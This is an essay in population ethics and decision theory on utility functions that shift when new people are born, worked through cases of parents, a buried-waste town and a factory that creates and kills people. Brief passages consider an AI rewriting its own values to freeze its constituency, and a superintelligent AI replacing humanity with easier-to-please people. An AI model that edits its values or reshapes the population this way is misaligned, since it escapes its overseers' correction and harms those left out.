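# Utility functions that change when new people are created: inconsistency, exploitation and the incentive to self-modify

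## Utility functions, populations and consistency over time

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Decision theory, the study of how an agent with given beliefs and aims should choose, usually treats this function as fixed. But a parent, a government or an artificial agent may care only about the people who exist when it decides, and then its utility function changes each time someone new is born or built. Such an agent can judge a plan best today and want to abandon it in ten years, even if everything in between went as it expected. The vocabulary for this problem comes from population ethics, which compares outcomes that contain different people, and from the economic theory of changing tastes.

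### What the function ranks and whom it counts

The outcomes are complete histories of the world. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, describes them as timeless, meaning that each runs from the remote past to the remote future and includes everyone who is ever born. Broome and Morton (1994), in *The Value of a Person*, debate how to value the creation of people. In his half of the work, John Broome writes each history as a row of numbers, one for each person's lifetime well-being. He uses a special symbol instead of a number for a person who never exists in that history, since never existing is not the same as having a well-being of zero.

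Well-being is how well one person's life goes for her, above zero if the life is good and below zero if it is bad. Utility belongs to the agent who is choosing, who may be someone else. The set of people whose well-being or preferences a utility function counts is its constituency. Let wᵢ(h) be the well-being of person i in history h. The simplest utility function with constituency C adds up wᵢ(h) only for the people in C. Adding is a convenient assumption that Greaves also makes, noting that similar problems arise for views that give priority to the worse off.

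The usual motive for leaving people out is an intuition that the philosopher Jan Narveson summed up in 1973: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Broome illustrates it with a couple who are sure that their child would have a good life, but who stay childless because their own lives will go better that way. Few people would think that the couple act wrongly. The common thought is that the goodness of the child's life is no reason to have her, rather than that the couple's interests outweigh hers.

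Broome finds two supporting arguments in Narveson's work. One is that a state of affairs can be better only if it is better for someone, and existing is not better for a person than never existing. The other is that people owe their duties to individuals, so a couple who decline to create someone have failed nobody. Broome adds, however, that if the new life would be bad, that counts against creating it.

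The slogan does not imply that a child who is certain to be born should count for nothing until her birth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* gives a cautious version of the underlying idea, on which a choice is wrong only if it is bad for at least one person who does or will exist. Turning neutrality into a utility function requires a rule for which people count, and the available rules differ considerably.

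### Three rules for picking the constituency

Presentism counts the people who exist at the time of decision. Actualism counts the people who actually exist, whether in the past, present or future. Necessitarianism counts the people who exist in every option being compared.

Suppose a town of 100 people must either bury some toxic waste or pay to ship it away. Burying it would leave each resident 1 unit better off than shipping it. After forty years, though, the buried waste would start to leak and lower the well-being of 200 people who are not yet born from 25 to 20 each. The same 200 people will be born whatever the town decides, and all the residents will live to meet them.

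On presentism, burying is better by 100, because only the residents count. On actualism and necessitarianism, the newcomers count too, and burying is worse by 900, because the residents gain 100 and the newcomers lose 1,000. Greaves objects to presentism with a starker case, a choice between blissful and hellish lives that affects only future people. Presentism ranks the two options as equally good. She finds few, if any, serious defenders of it. Presentism is still central to this subject, because an agent follows it if the agent is told to serve the people who exist and checks who they are before each decision. The agent's utility function then changes whenever a new person is created.

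The other two rules do better in the town only because the same people are born either way, which is seldom true of real policies. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, even a tiny change in the timing of a conception will probably produce a different child, so any large policy changes who is born. Suppose burying leads to one set of 200 people at 20 each, and shipping leads to an entirely different 200 at 25 each. Because none of these people exists in both histories, the necessitarian constituency shrinks to the 100 residents, and burying wins by 100 again.

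Actualism also has a problem, because its ranking of the two outcomes can depend on which one the town chooses. If the town buries the waste, the actual people are the residents and the set at 20, who would not exist if the town shipped it. Burying then ranks higher, provided that absence contributes nothing to the sum. If the town ships the waste, shipping ranks higher by the same reasoning. Greaves calls this unacceptable, since which outcome is better should not depend on which one comes about.

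Necessitarian rankings also depend on the menu of options. If the version with the same 200 newcomers gains a third option, in which the residents have no children, then no newcomer exists in every option. All 200 drop out of the constituency, and burying now ranks above shipping, though neither option has changed. (Broome's constituency principle, which applies much the same test to two options at a time, leads to contradictions of its own.) The menu also shrinks over time. Once a child is born, she exists in every remaining option, so her birth can change a necessitarian agent's ranking too.

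### Re-indexed, frozen and history-dependent functions

Agents that start out caring about present people can differ in how they treat people created later. Pₜ is the set of people who exist at time t, and P₀ is the set of people who exist on a chosen starting date.

- A re-indexed utility function is Uₜ(h) = the sum of wᵢ(h) over everyone in Pₜ, with the constituency reset at each time of decision.
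- A frozen utility function is U₀(h) = the sum of wᵢ(h) over everyone in P₀, at the starting date and ever after.
- A history-dependent utility function is V(h), one function of the whole history, with no date attached.

In the original town, where the same 200 people are born either way, a re-indexed agent rates burying 100 better than the alternative before the births and 900 worse after them. A frozen agent always rates it 100 better, even once the 200 are living next door. A history-dependent agent's rating depends on what V contains. If V adds up the well-being of everyone who ever lives, the agent rates burying 900 worse from the start, but it is no longer neutral about creating happy people.

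V can also depend on the past. For example, it might subtract something for every person who has been killed. The agent's next action would then depend on who had already lived and died, but its ranking of whole histories would never change, because any killings are part of the histories being ranked.

The economist Partha Dasgupta proposed a milder version of the re-indexed function. As Broome reports the proposal, each population ranks outcomes in its own way, giving outsiders less weight than members. A re-indexed function is the extreme case, which gives outsiders no weight. Broome doubts that any community could justify ignoring outsiders entirely. He also thinks it is a mistake to picture the unborn as outsiders waiting to be admitted, since no one has an interest in being created.

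### Time inconsistency

Shefrin (2025) observes that when economists speak of changing utility functions, they typically mean that people appear to change their minds over time. For example, someone puts a task off until tomorrow, then puts it off again the next day. The classic analysis is Strotz (1956), *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, which imagines a person who picks the best plan of consumption by his present standard and is free to reconsider it later. He generally won't keep to the plan, even if his expectations about his future desires and means all come true. This is time inconsistency, in which the later self prefers to depart from the plan the earlier self judged best, despite having learned nothing new.

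In Strotz's model, the inconsistency comes from discounting rewards by their distance from the present. Suppose an agent gives full weight to rewards today, a weight of 0.5 to rewards tomorrow and 0.4 to rewards the day after. It must choose between 10 units tomorrow and 15 the day after. Today it values these at 5 and 6, so it plans to wait for the 15. A day later it values them at 10 and 7.5, so it takes the 10.

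Strotz showed that an agent will keep to plans of this sort when it reconsiders them only if the weight falls by the same proportion in each period, as in 1, 0.5, 0.25. Moving forward a day then multiplies every weight by the same constant, which preserves the agent's ranking of its options and therefore its choices.

A birth, by contrast, adds a new term to the sum, the newcomer's well-being, and no rescaling of the old terms can reproduce the effect. The ranking of the histories still open may stay the same if every remaining option is equally good for the newcomer, or if what is good for her is also good for the others. In the town, the ranking changes. Although it knew about the leak and the births all along, a re-indexed agent that planned to bury the waste and leave it will want to dig it up once the 200 people exist, if doing so harms the residents by less than 1,000 units.

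Strotz considered a similar case, a family of brothers who each care about a weighted sum of the brothers' interests. The oldest always divides the yearly proceeds of an estate, and everyone knows that each year the oldest will die and the next will take over. The brother in charge might set up an irrevocable trust, or he might give his favourites extra while he can, knowing that they will be out of favour later. Strotz concluded that a single person over time is also a series of individuals. On his view, the principle that people's own preferences should govern has no clear meaning until someone specifies which date's preferences. With a re-indexed function, the series consists of different constituencies, and the function doesn't determine which constituency's preferences should govern.

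### Naive, sophisticated and committed choice

Strotz described two ways to cope with changing tastes. A person can *precommit*, by removing or penalising his later options, or *plan consistently*, by choosing the best of the plans he will actually carry out. Robert Pollak, in *Consistent Planning* (1968), contrasted the consistent planner, whom he called sophisticated, with a naive one. From 1976 on, Peter Hammond extended the analysis to general sequences of choices.

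Ulysses is the standard example, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets it out as a decision tree. He must sail past the Sirens, whose song will make him want to stay on their island for ever. He can sail unbound or order his crew to tie him to the mast. Before he sets out, he ranks hearing the song and going home unbound first, going home after the humiliation of the mast second, and staying on the island last.

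A naive Ulysses assumes that every path through the tree is open to him. He sails free, hears the song and stays, the outcome he originally ranked lowest. A sophisticated Ulysses reasons backwards from what he will want at the island, sees that he would not sail home unbound, and has himself tied to the mast. Committed choice means using such a device to bind one's later self to a plan. A sophisticated chooser can commit only if a device is available. Without a rope, Ulysses would have to take some other route or stay in port.

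Even with the rope, he arrives humiliated, when a man with steadier preferences could have arrived in comfort. For an AI that could rewrite its own utility function, rewriting it would serve the same purpose as the rope. But foresight does not always change behaviour. Pollak found that when well-being from consumption follows a logarithmic curve, naive and sophisticated savers save the same amounts.

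Some philosophers defend resolute choice, which means sticking to the original plan without anything that binds the agent to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises the question of what it could mean to choose against one's own preferences for the sake of an earlier plan. If the agent cares about honouring its commitments, that concern belongs in its ranking of outcomes. This reply has some force for re-indexed agents. An agent that gave weight to its promises to an earlier constituency would not be purely re-indexed, because its ranking would depend partly on the past.

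### Money pumps and changes of mind that are not faults

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice*, a series of choices can serve a person's concerns badly even though each choice seems well suited to them. One example is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable when offered but together guarantee a loss. Suppose a woman holds a blue ticket for a show on Wednesday. On Monday she prefers red tickets to blue, but on Tuesday she will predictably prefer blue to red. A dealer charges her 1 unit to swap blue for red on Monday and 1 unit to swap back on Tuesday. She ends up with a blue ticket again and 2 units less, which is worse than refusing both trades according to her preferences on either day.

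The argument is meant to show that, whether or not any such dealer exists, her preferences over time are jointly self-defeating, in that she follows a strategy that is worse by her own standards than another she could have followed. How much the argument shows depends on how she chooses. If she is sophisticated, she will foresee Tuesday's trade and refuse Monday's, so the money pump fails.

*Consistency* also has a weaker sense. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* calls preferences "effectively consistent" if an agent with them never revises its plan, and presents this as a way to lessen exposure to Dutch books, the betting equivalent of money pumps. But an agent that no dealer can exploit may still be losing something. Ulysses pays to have fewer options, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can read many sure losses in this literature as an aversion to further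 choices or new information. Hammond argued that only an agent who satisfies all of standard expected utility theory can always carry out the plan it first judged best. His critics dispute both his assumption of sophisticated choice and his notion of consistency.

Many changes of plan involve no fault. A family that cancels a picnic when it starts to rain has learned something, and its plan was presumably to go if the weather was dry. Under conditionalisation, the standard rule for learning, an agent that becomes certain of a fact should believe everything else to the degree it already did on the supposition of that fact. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent who follows this rule and maximises expected utility will always accept free evidence that may bear on its decision. A new option can also change a plan without any fault. A diner who switches to a dish that has just been added to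 the menu may still rank the other dishes as before.

Births can bring both new facts and new options, so a change of plan after a birth proves little by itself. Almost any agent would do something differently after learning of an unplanned pregnancy, for example. The test is whether the agent would still depart from its plan if it had foreseen with certainty both the birth and everything it would then be able to do. An agent with a single function V has no reason to, because its plan already covered what to do after the birth. A re-indexed agent may, because its ranking changes on the day the child is born, however long it has known that the child was coming.

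## Parents deciding on a second child

Unlike the residents of the town with the buried waste, where the same 200 people would be born whatever the residents chose, parents decide whether a new person will be born at all. Broome's half of Broome and Morton includes a simple case in which a couple with one child are deciding whether to have a second. If they do, they can divide their resources equally between the children or favour the first. The decision affects only the children's well-being, not the couple's or anyone else's.

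| Outcome | First child | Second child |
|---|---|---|
| One child | 5 | never exists |
| Unequal split | 6 | 1 |
| Equal split | 4 | 4 |

Broome uses the case, a version of Derek Parfit's "mere addition paradox", to argue against the constituency principle, on which the better of two outcomes is the one that is better for the people who exist in both. On this principle, the unequal split is better than having one child, because the first child has 6 instead of 5, and having one child is better than the equal split, because she has 5 instead of 4. But both children exist in either split, and the equal split seems better because its total is higher and evenly shared. The principle therefore ranks the three outcomes in a circle.

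The philosopher Larry Temkin concluded from similar cases that "better than" can be circular, because different considerations matter in different comparisons. Broome replies that "better" is the comparative of "good", and that comparatives are always transitive. (If Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Cat, Ann must be taller than Cat.) Parents with a re-indexed utility function avoid this circularity only because they make the conflicting judgements at different times.

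### Naive, sophisticated and committed parents

Suppose the parents give the second child's well-being no weight before she is born and full weight afterwards. Before the birth they count only the first child, so they rate the unequal split at 6, having one child at 5 and the equal split at 4. After the birth, having just one child is no longer an option. They count both children, so they rate the equal split at 8 and the unequal split at 7.

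Naive parents have the second child, intending to favour the first. Once the baby arrives, they change their minds and split everything equally. The first child ends up with 4, the outcome her parents originally ranked last, although they have learned nothing unexpected and nobody has tricked them.

Sophisticated parents foresee that they would split equally if they had a second child. They therefore compare 5 for stopping at one child with 4 for having another, and they stop. They avoid the outcome they rank last but also miss the one they rank first, which they could reach if their preferences didn't later change.

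Committed parents have the second child after tying up most of the money, perhaps in an irrevocable trust for the first. This gets them the 6, which by their standard before the birth is 1 unit better than stopping at one child, so they would give up any amount below 1 unit to set up the trust. After the birth they would give up any amount below 1 unit to get out of it, because they now rate the equal split 1 unit higher. The trust therefore works only if breaking it would mean giving up at least 1 unit.

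Parents who could edit their own values would not need a trust. They could freeze their utility function before the birth, so that it counted only the first child for good, and they would then carry out the unequal split quite willingly. This is the incentive to freeze in its simplest form. An agent that expects its constituency to grow can do better, by its present standard, if it prevents the growth. The second child bears the cost, since she gets a life at 1 instead of 4 and parents who give her no weight. (Case One, an example from the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, has the same structure.)

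This incentive arises when a newcomer would benefit the people who already count, but only on terms that the parents will reject once she counts too. If the unequal split gave the first child only 4.5, the parents would prefer to stop at one and would gain nothing from a trust.

Giving the second child no weight is an extreme assumption. Suppose the parents instead give her a weight μ between 0 and 1 before the birth, and full weight afterwards. Before the birth, they rate having one child at 5, the unequal split at 6 + μ and the equal split at 4 + 4μ.

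| μ | One child | Unequal split | Equal split | Sophisticated parents | Gain from binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6 | 4 | stop at one child | 1 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 6.2 | 4.8 | stop at one child | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6.5 | 6 | have a second and split equally | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 6.8 | 7.2 | have a second and split equally | 0 |

By the parents' standard before the birth, the gain from binding at first rises with the weight they give the second child, because even the unequal split gives her a life worth living. Above a weight of one quarter, sophisticated parents have the second child even without binding, and the gain starts to shrink. It disappears only at a weight of two thirds, when the parents prefer the equal split even before she is born. Caring a little about future people therefore doesn't remove the incentive to bind, and can strengthen it.

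### Dasgupta's two-stage procedure

Partha Dasgupta argued in *Lives and well-being* (1988) that non-existence is not a state, and that we should not expect a single ethical ordering of outcomes when we can choose the size of future generations. Broome examines Dasgupta's 1993 version of this view, in which each population ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of well-being, with a lower weight for people outside it.

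In the family's case, the existing population includes the parents and the first child. If it gives the second child a weight below one quarter, having one child ranks above the equal split, because her 4 units count for less than the 1 unit the first child would lose. But the unequal split ranks above both. If each population did what was best by its own ranking, the parents should have a second child and neglect her.

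Dasgupta avoids this result with a procedure in two stages:

1. For each possible population, take the options in which exactly those people exist, and select the one that this population ranks highest. Since everyone in these options is a member, this is the option with the highest unweighted total.
2. The people who have to decide compare the selected options by their own ranking, with the lower weight for outsiders, and choose the best.

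At the first stage, the equal split beats the unequal split by 8 to 7, which eliminates the unequal split whatever the weight μ. Having one child has no competitor at this stage, so it also advances. At the second stage, the parents compare 5 for having one child with 4 + 4μ for having two and treating them equally. They should stop at one child if μ is below one quarter, and have a second and treat both equally if it is above.

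Sophisticated parents make the same choices, but for a different reason. They reject the unequal split because they know they would not go through with it, so they would decide differently if they could set up an irrevocable trust. Parents who follow Dasgupta's procedure have already ruled out the unequal split, so the trust is no use to them. If they accept the procedure, they have no incentive to bind themselves or freeze their values.

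### Broome's two objections

Broome grants that the theory is coherent and gives plausible answers in some cases, but he doubts its foundations, starting with the reason for discounting the second child. Dasgupta compares a population to a community such as a family, whose members have special claims on each other that outsiders lack. On this view, the second child has an interest in the equal split happening, because she exists in it, but the first child's interest may outweigh hers.

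Broome thinks we misrepresent the intuition that creating people is neutral if we treat it as one population's point of view. The intuition is that the child has no interest in being created in the first place, and anyone can accept this, including the child herself if she is born.

The weights also cause problems in a simpler case. Suppose a couple can have no child, a child at 1 or a child at 2, and their choice affects nobody else. Most people who share the intuition would say that the couple may remain childless, but that if they have a child, they should give her the better life. The first stage of Dasgupta's procedure rules out the child at 1. But at the second stage, any weight above zero implies that the couple should have the child at 2. Only a weight of zero, which Broome rejects as too extreme, leaves them free to remain childless.

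This objection also applies to the parents in the earlier example who gave the second child no weight before her birth. The intuition supports only the claim that she has no interest in whether she is born, but a weight of zero also implies that, if she is born, it doesn't matter whether she gets 1 or 4.

Broome's other objection is that the two stages don't describe sophisticated choice by a whole population, which has to allow for what its successors will do. Dasgupta says only what later populations *ought* to do, and Broome points out that it would be naive to assume they will do it. Sophisticated choice also wouldn't explain what the parents should do if they could settle the split before conceiving the second child. Broome thinks it plausible that they should choose the equal split, and that Dasgupta would agree, but the unequal split is better by the ranking of the population that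 exists at that point.

The earlier population therefore seems to be directly bound by the later population's ranking, even when the later population will have no say in the matter. Broome says he does not know what relative betterness amounts to in that case. It is meant to describe what is morally better from a population's point of view, not what is in that population's interest, but the population should sometimes choose the option that is worse by that measure.

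I think that Dasgupta, in *Birth and Death* (2016), answers a different charge.

Critics had called his theory incoherent because it does not yield one ranking of outcomes. He replies that it would be incoherent only if someone had to evaluate outcomes "from nowhere", whereas on his theory the ranking depends on the state of affairs they evaluate from. This resolves the circle, since the conflicting rankings belong to different standpoints. But the parents have one standpoint before the birth and another after it, and they still need to know which to use for a decision they cannot reverse.

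### Sharing equally with the next generation

*Birth and Death* became the main essay in Dasgupta's book *Time and the Generations* (2019), where he calls his view generation-relative utilitarianism. He and S. J. Beard also set it out in a paper in Roussos and Bowman (2021), *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations*. The view borrows from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who argued that people may give somewhat more weight to their own interests than to other people's. Prospective parents therefore give less weight to the well-being of children they might have than to their own well-being, but they know that once a child exists, they will want to share equally with her. Dasgupta and Beard describe this as a gap between parents' concern for a child before she exists and their concern afterward, which has no counterpart in classical utilitarianism.

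In their model, a generation of N₀ identical adults chooses how many children to have, N₁. The adults then produce a fixed output, and everyone consumes an equal share of it, C. If w(C) is the well-being of a person who consumes C, the adults choose N₁ to maximise

V = N₀·w(C) + μ·N₁·w(C).

One more child adds μ·w(C) to this sum but leaves everyone else with a little less to consume. The adults stop having children when the gain no longer exceeds the loss. If μ is low, they stop early, while everyone is still well off.

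The best world population depends heavily on μ, the weight given to potential people. Dasgupta and Beard try μ = 0.05, which they call "a lunge in the dark", and suppose that life becomes worth living at 1,500 dollars a year. The best population is then about 2.4 billion, with 17,250 dollars each. With full weight for potential people, it is 80 billion, and the same formulas give about 3,000 dollars each. The ecological data behind these figures are very crude, so they illustrate the theory and are not serious estimates. The model also implies that richer households should have more children, though Dasgupta and Beard acknowledge that they generally have fewer.

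Because everyone gets the same share, the adults can't choose anything like the unequal split, though they would want to. With the same weight and the same curve for well-being, V is highest, for any given number of children, when each adult consumes about four and a half times as much as each child. (On that curve, the benefit of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the square of consumption, and the square root of 1/0.05 is about 4.5.) A generation that cared only about maximising V would therefore try to fix the shares before its children were born.

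Dasgupta and Beard would not allow this. They say that the lower weight limits births but does not justify giving less weight to other people. But then equal sharing is a moral limit as well as a forecast of how parents will feel, and that limit comes from outside V. Here too, Broome's question about what the earlier ranking is for applies.

If equal sharing is only a forecast, it matters how well each generation predicts the next. Maskin, in *Commentary on Partha Dasgupta's Birth and Death*, agrees with Dasgupta that population choices over many generations are like moves in a game. Dasgupta proposed to solve the game with a Nash equilibrium, in which each generation takes the choices of later ones as given. Maskin prefers a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each generation allows for how later ones would respond to its own choice. If people today had more children, for example, those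 children might have fewer. This is sophisticated choice by a whole society, and like the sophisticated parents, a generation that chooses this way can still wish it could control what its successors choose.

### Love that comes after the birth

Most people would be troubled by parents whose concern did not grow when their baby arrived. This suggests another defence of the re-indexed parents, which is that the change in their preferences is a fitting response to the birth and needs no correction.

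The philosopher David Velleman offers some support for this in *Persons in Prospect* (2008), where he argues that love for a particular child is essentially retrospective. Nobody can conceive a child out of love for her, because the love isn't possible until she exists. Parents may know every relevant fact about the birth in advance and still be unable to love her yet. Their preferences could then reasonably change without any new information.

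Velleman also thinks that conflicting attitudes to the same birth can both make sense, and that a person doesn't have to give up either one. He discusses Parfit's case of a fourteen-year-old girl who has a son. If she had waited, she would have had a different child, so her son owes his existence to her decision. The son may be glad that he was born and still think that she was wrong to have a child at fourteen. According to Velleman, the son is glad when he thinks of himself as this particular person, and regretful when he thinks of himself as the child his mother had at fourteen.

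However, only the son's reason for blaming the girl could have counted in her decision. His reason for being glad depends on his existence, so it could not have given her a reason to have him. He blames her because parents owe any child they create a good enough start in life, which she could have considered before having him. Velleman bases this duty on the importance of human life and not on the child's interests, but it still applies before anyone knows which child it will concern.

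If this is right, the attachment reply justifies only part of the re-indexed parents' change. It is fitting for them to love the second child only once she exists, but it doesn't follow that her treatment should count for nothing beforehand. Parents who set up the trust are planning to give her a life at 1 when they could give her one at 4, and the objection to that doesn't depend on their having met her.

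In *The View from Here* (2013), R. Jay Wallace argues that loving someone commits us to affirming the conditions that made their life possible, even when the original decision was a mistake. Elizabeth Harman, in a 2009 paper on "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning, argues that being glad about a decision can be reasonable without showing that the decision was right. Both points apply to the naive parents, who will probably be glad they had their second child and would not go back to having only one. Sophisticated parents can predict that gladness too, but it doesn't oblige them to have the child, since they would also have had good reason to be content with one.

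The reply gives parents a reason not to freeze their values. If they think their future love for the second child is fitting, they should see a plan to prevent that love as a plan to become worse parents. But a utility function that gives the child no weight before the birth doesn't include this reason, so parents who act on it already care about something the function leaves out.

They could include that concern in a single function that never changes. For example, they might count the first child's well-being and subtract half of any gap between the siblings. Having one child would then score 5, the equal split 4 and the unequal split 3.5, both before and after the birth. These parents would stop at one child and would not need a trust. If they did have a second, they would treat the two equally. Oddly, though, they would count it as a loss if the younger child did better than the older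 one. If the first child stayed at 4 and the second rose to 8, the score would fall from 4 to 2.

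## A factory that creates and destroys people

The second child in Broome's example has a life worth living however her parents treat her, but other new people may die soon after they come into existence. Such cases involve a further judgement, shared by most people, that killing someone is much worse than not creating her. Yet both can leave the world in the same state. If a man of twenty dies today, he won't be alive tomorrow, and the same would be true if his parents had decided long ago to have no children.

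Part of the difference lies in side effects, since murders frighten and grieve other people. But most people would also condemn the painless murder of a hermit whose death nobody discovers. Some forms of utilitarianism can't easily explain why. *Aggregating utility across time* describes a simple form in which only well-being ultimately matters, and well-being belongs to a person at a particular time. On that view, painlessly killing the hermit and immediately creating an equally happy one makes nothing worse.

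### Giving the utility function a memory

One remedy is for the utility function to include a record of everyone ever born and subtract a point each year for every person on it who is dead. Killing and replacing the hermit then ranks below letting him live, because his death incurs the penalty. Creating and then killing someone ranks below never creating them, because someone who was never born isn't on the record. If bringing a dead person back ever becomes possible, it will rank above creating someone new, because only the revival removes a penalty.

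A more general version records the highest well-being each person has reached and penalises any later shortfall. Suppose one person has 50 units of well-being, and creating a second person would leave each with 25. The total would still be 50, but the first person would be 25 below her peak, so the score would fall to 25. Death is the special case in which well-being drops to zero.

This version has the odd consequence, though, that an agent would try to prevent good days. If someone who normally has 50 units has 80 for one day, she gains 30 that day and incurs a penalty of 30 every day afterwards.

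The memory could work in two ways, each with a serious problem. A single history-dependent function could cover every birth and death from the start, including those still to come. Or the function could change at each birth, so that it gives no weight to a person's death until she is born.

### A penalty that never ends

The single function runs into trouble because everyone dies. Even perfect medicine could not keep people alive for ever in a universe that is running down. If a woman lives for 80 years at 1 unit a year, her life adds 80 units, and each year after her death subtracts 1. The penalties cancel out those 80 units within 80 years, and a thousand years after her death her existence has a score of −920. If the future is infinite, the total penalty has no limit. Cutting the yearly penalty to a thousandth of a unit only delays the point of cancellation to 80,000 years after her death.

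This function also reverses the judgement that motivated it. Killing the woman at 40 lowers total utility by 80 units, 40 from lost well-being and 40 from 40 extra years of penalties. Creating her lowers it by 920 over the same period. An agent that maximised this function would therefore regard having a child as far worse than killing an adult.

Past deaths don't affect the agent's choices unless it can revive some of the dead. If 20 billion people have died permanently, every future open to the agent loses the same 20 billion units a year, so those penalties can't change how it ranks the futures. Only deaths that the agent can still affect cause the difficulty, and the surest way to avoid those is to create nobody.

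### The factory and the poison

If the function changes at each birth, the agent no longer has this reason to avoid creating people, because the function gives a future person's death no weight until she is born. The result is a re-indexed utility function, except that it still includes people after they die.

But imagine a factory that will rapidly create people and then painlessly destroy them. Before it opens, the agent has no objection, because none of these people exist yet. Once the factory is running, the agent thinks everything that has happened there is terrible, but it still has no reason to intervene, because it can't help the people who have already died and doesn't yet care about the people who will be created next.

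Suppose, for illustration, that each death at the factory is a loss of 100 units, creating a person is neither a gain nor a loss, and the agent can close the factory at any time at a loss of 1 unit. The factory will create 1,000 people, one after another, and destroy each of them before the agent can act.

At the start, the agent scores closing the factory at −1 and leaving it open at 0. After 300 deaths, it scores closing at −30,001 and leaving it open at −30,000. The past deaths lower both scores equally, so they don't affect the choice, and the agent never closes the factory. When the factory has finished, the agent's score is −100,000. By the same standard, closing the factory at the start would have scored −1.

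The agent sticks to its plan to leave the factory open, so its behaviour is effectively consistent. The inconsistency appears only in how it judges the past, because its final utility function ranks the plan it followed far below the alternative, even though it has learned nothing new.

A re-indexed agent will also harm people who would exist anyway, so a defender can't just reply that closing the factory would have done nothing for its victims, who would then never have existed. For example, a poison might act on embryos just after conception and painlessly shorten the children's lives from 80 years to 40. The same children are born with or without the poison, so each of them loses 40 years, and actualism and necessitarianism both count this loss. The agent will still release the poison for any benefit to people who already exist, however small. After the births, it will give up a great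 deal for an antidote.

The agent's objection to a killing therefore depends on when it decides. It would refuse to kill a living child for a small benefit, but before her conception it would be willing to build a machine that kills her when she is thirteen. Suppose a couple with these values love babies but can't stand teenagers. They would care about the child by the time she was a teenager, so they couldn't count on killing her themselves and would have to automate it in advance.

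### Selling the victims back

Now suppose the factory keeps each person alive for a day, and its operator offers to release her for a price. Once she exists, her death would lower the agent's utility by 100 units, so it will pay 99 to save her. The next day the factory creates someone else, and the operator makes the same offer.

A naive agent never closes the factory, because each time it plans to spend nothing on people who don't exist yet. It ends up spending 99,000 units on 1,000 releases. Nobody dies, but closing the factory at the start would also have prevented any deaths, and for only 1 unit. This is a money pump, because every utility function the agent has had ranks closing the factory at the start above what it actually did.

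A sophisticated agent does better. Before the factory opens, it foresees that its future self would spend 99,000 units of its money on strangers, so it closes the factory. It cares only about the money. If the operator stopped offering to release people, the agent would leave the factory open and let all 1,000 die.

| Agent | No releases for sale | Releases for sale at 99 each |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, re-indexed | pays nothing; 1,000 die | pays 99,000; nobody dies |
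| Sophisticated, re-indexed | pays nothing; 1,000 die | closes the factory for 1; nobody dies |
| Committed, re-indexed | pays nothing; 1,000 die | pays 0.5 to bind itself; 1,000 die |
| Single function, 100 per death | closes the factory for 1; nobody dies | closes the factory for 1; nobody dies |

The committed agent in the table can pay 0.5 units to lock its money away so that it can't pay for any releases. By the values it holds before the factory opens, this is better than closing the factory, because it costs half a unit less and the deaths don't count. Rewriting its own values so that they stopped changing would have the same effect. Either step protects the agent from the operator, but the victims then have no one to pay for their release.

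Paying for releases is not itself a mistake, since any agent that assigns a disutility of 100 to a death will pay 99 to prevent one if it has no cheaper way, even if its utility function never changes. The re-indexed agent's distinctive mistake is to turn down the cheaper way while it is available. If revival were possible, the operator could even wait until each victim had died and then sell her back, and the agent would pay almost 100 to undo each death while still refusing to pay 1 to prevent the next.

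### The case for counting only present people

*Total Utility is Illusionary*, a 2014 post on the discussion site LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer PlatypusNinja, defends a utility function that changes in this way. It begins with Bob, a stamp collector who gains 1 unit of utility for each stamp he collects. He later discovers films and gains 10 units for each one he sees. One day he wakes up disliking stamps, and from then on he gains 1 unit for each stamp he gets rid of.

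PlatypusNinja sees no good answer to whether the stamps Bob once enjoyed collecting should still count towards his lifetime total, but thinks Bob doesn't need one because he can decide what to do next without knowing the total.

PlatypusNinja then applies this idea to a government that makes decisions for its citizens. If it maximises their total well-being, it may keep adding citizens until everyone is miserable. If it maximises the average, it may kill the unhappiest. PlatypusNinja argues that both policies go wrong because the government's choices change whose well-being it counts. The post's alternative, "delta utilitarianism", ranks each option by the difference it would make to the people who are citizens when the government decides.

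An AI could have a similar motive. Wei Dai's *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* warns that a superintelligent AI built to satisfy whoever exists might replace humanity with people who are easier to please. An AI that counted only the preferences of the present population would not have this motive.

But comparing differences doesn't solve these problems by itself. As one commenter on the post observed, subtracting one option's total from another's cancels out everything before the decision, so differences and totals give the same ranking. Differences may still help if the totals are infinite. PlatypusNinja replied that the key is to explicitly refuse to count a new person's preferences when deciding whether to create her. That refusal stops the government from adding miserable citizens, but it also keeps the factory open.

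Another commenter asked how much prospective parents should pay for a technology that would protect their baby from serious genetic disease. Under delta utilitarianism, they should pay something, because they would be happier with a healthy child. But the theory doesn't count the benefit to the child, so that amount is probably too low. The re-indexed agent makes the same error about the poison.

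PlatypusNinja accepts that the view is inconsistent over time, but argues that any group's values will be, because its members' preferences change and people join and leave, so decision procedures have to cope with inconsistency. This is a reasonable point about changes that nobody can predict, such as Bob's sudden dislike of stamps. It is less persuasive when the agent can foresee the change. The head of a school can order enough desks for next year's new pupils before they arrive. The agent likewise knows that 1,000 people are due at the factory, and the fact that groups change doesn't prevent it from taking them into account.

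### Scoring each life once

The penalty grows without limit because the function adds to it for every year that a person is dead. The agent tolerates the factory because the function gives no weight to a death until the victim exists. A history-dependent function can avoid both problems with the memory by giving each whole life one score, whenever that life takes place, and adding up the scores.

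Suppose never existing and living out a natural lifespan both score 0, while a life that someone cuts short scores −100. An agent with this function closes the factory at once, since the 1,000 deaths would lower the total score by 100,000. It is indifferent to creating people who will die of old age, but it ranks creating someone and then killing her below never creating her. Its ranking of histories never changes, so the operator can't profit from a change of mind.

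This function also distinguishes cases that the perpetual penalty treats alike. On a planet where people live happily for a thousand years and then die painlessly, having a child seems perfectly acceptable, even though she will die. It doesn't seem acceptable for the couple who can't stand teenagers to have happy babies and arrange for a machine to kill them at thirteen.

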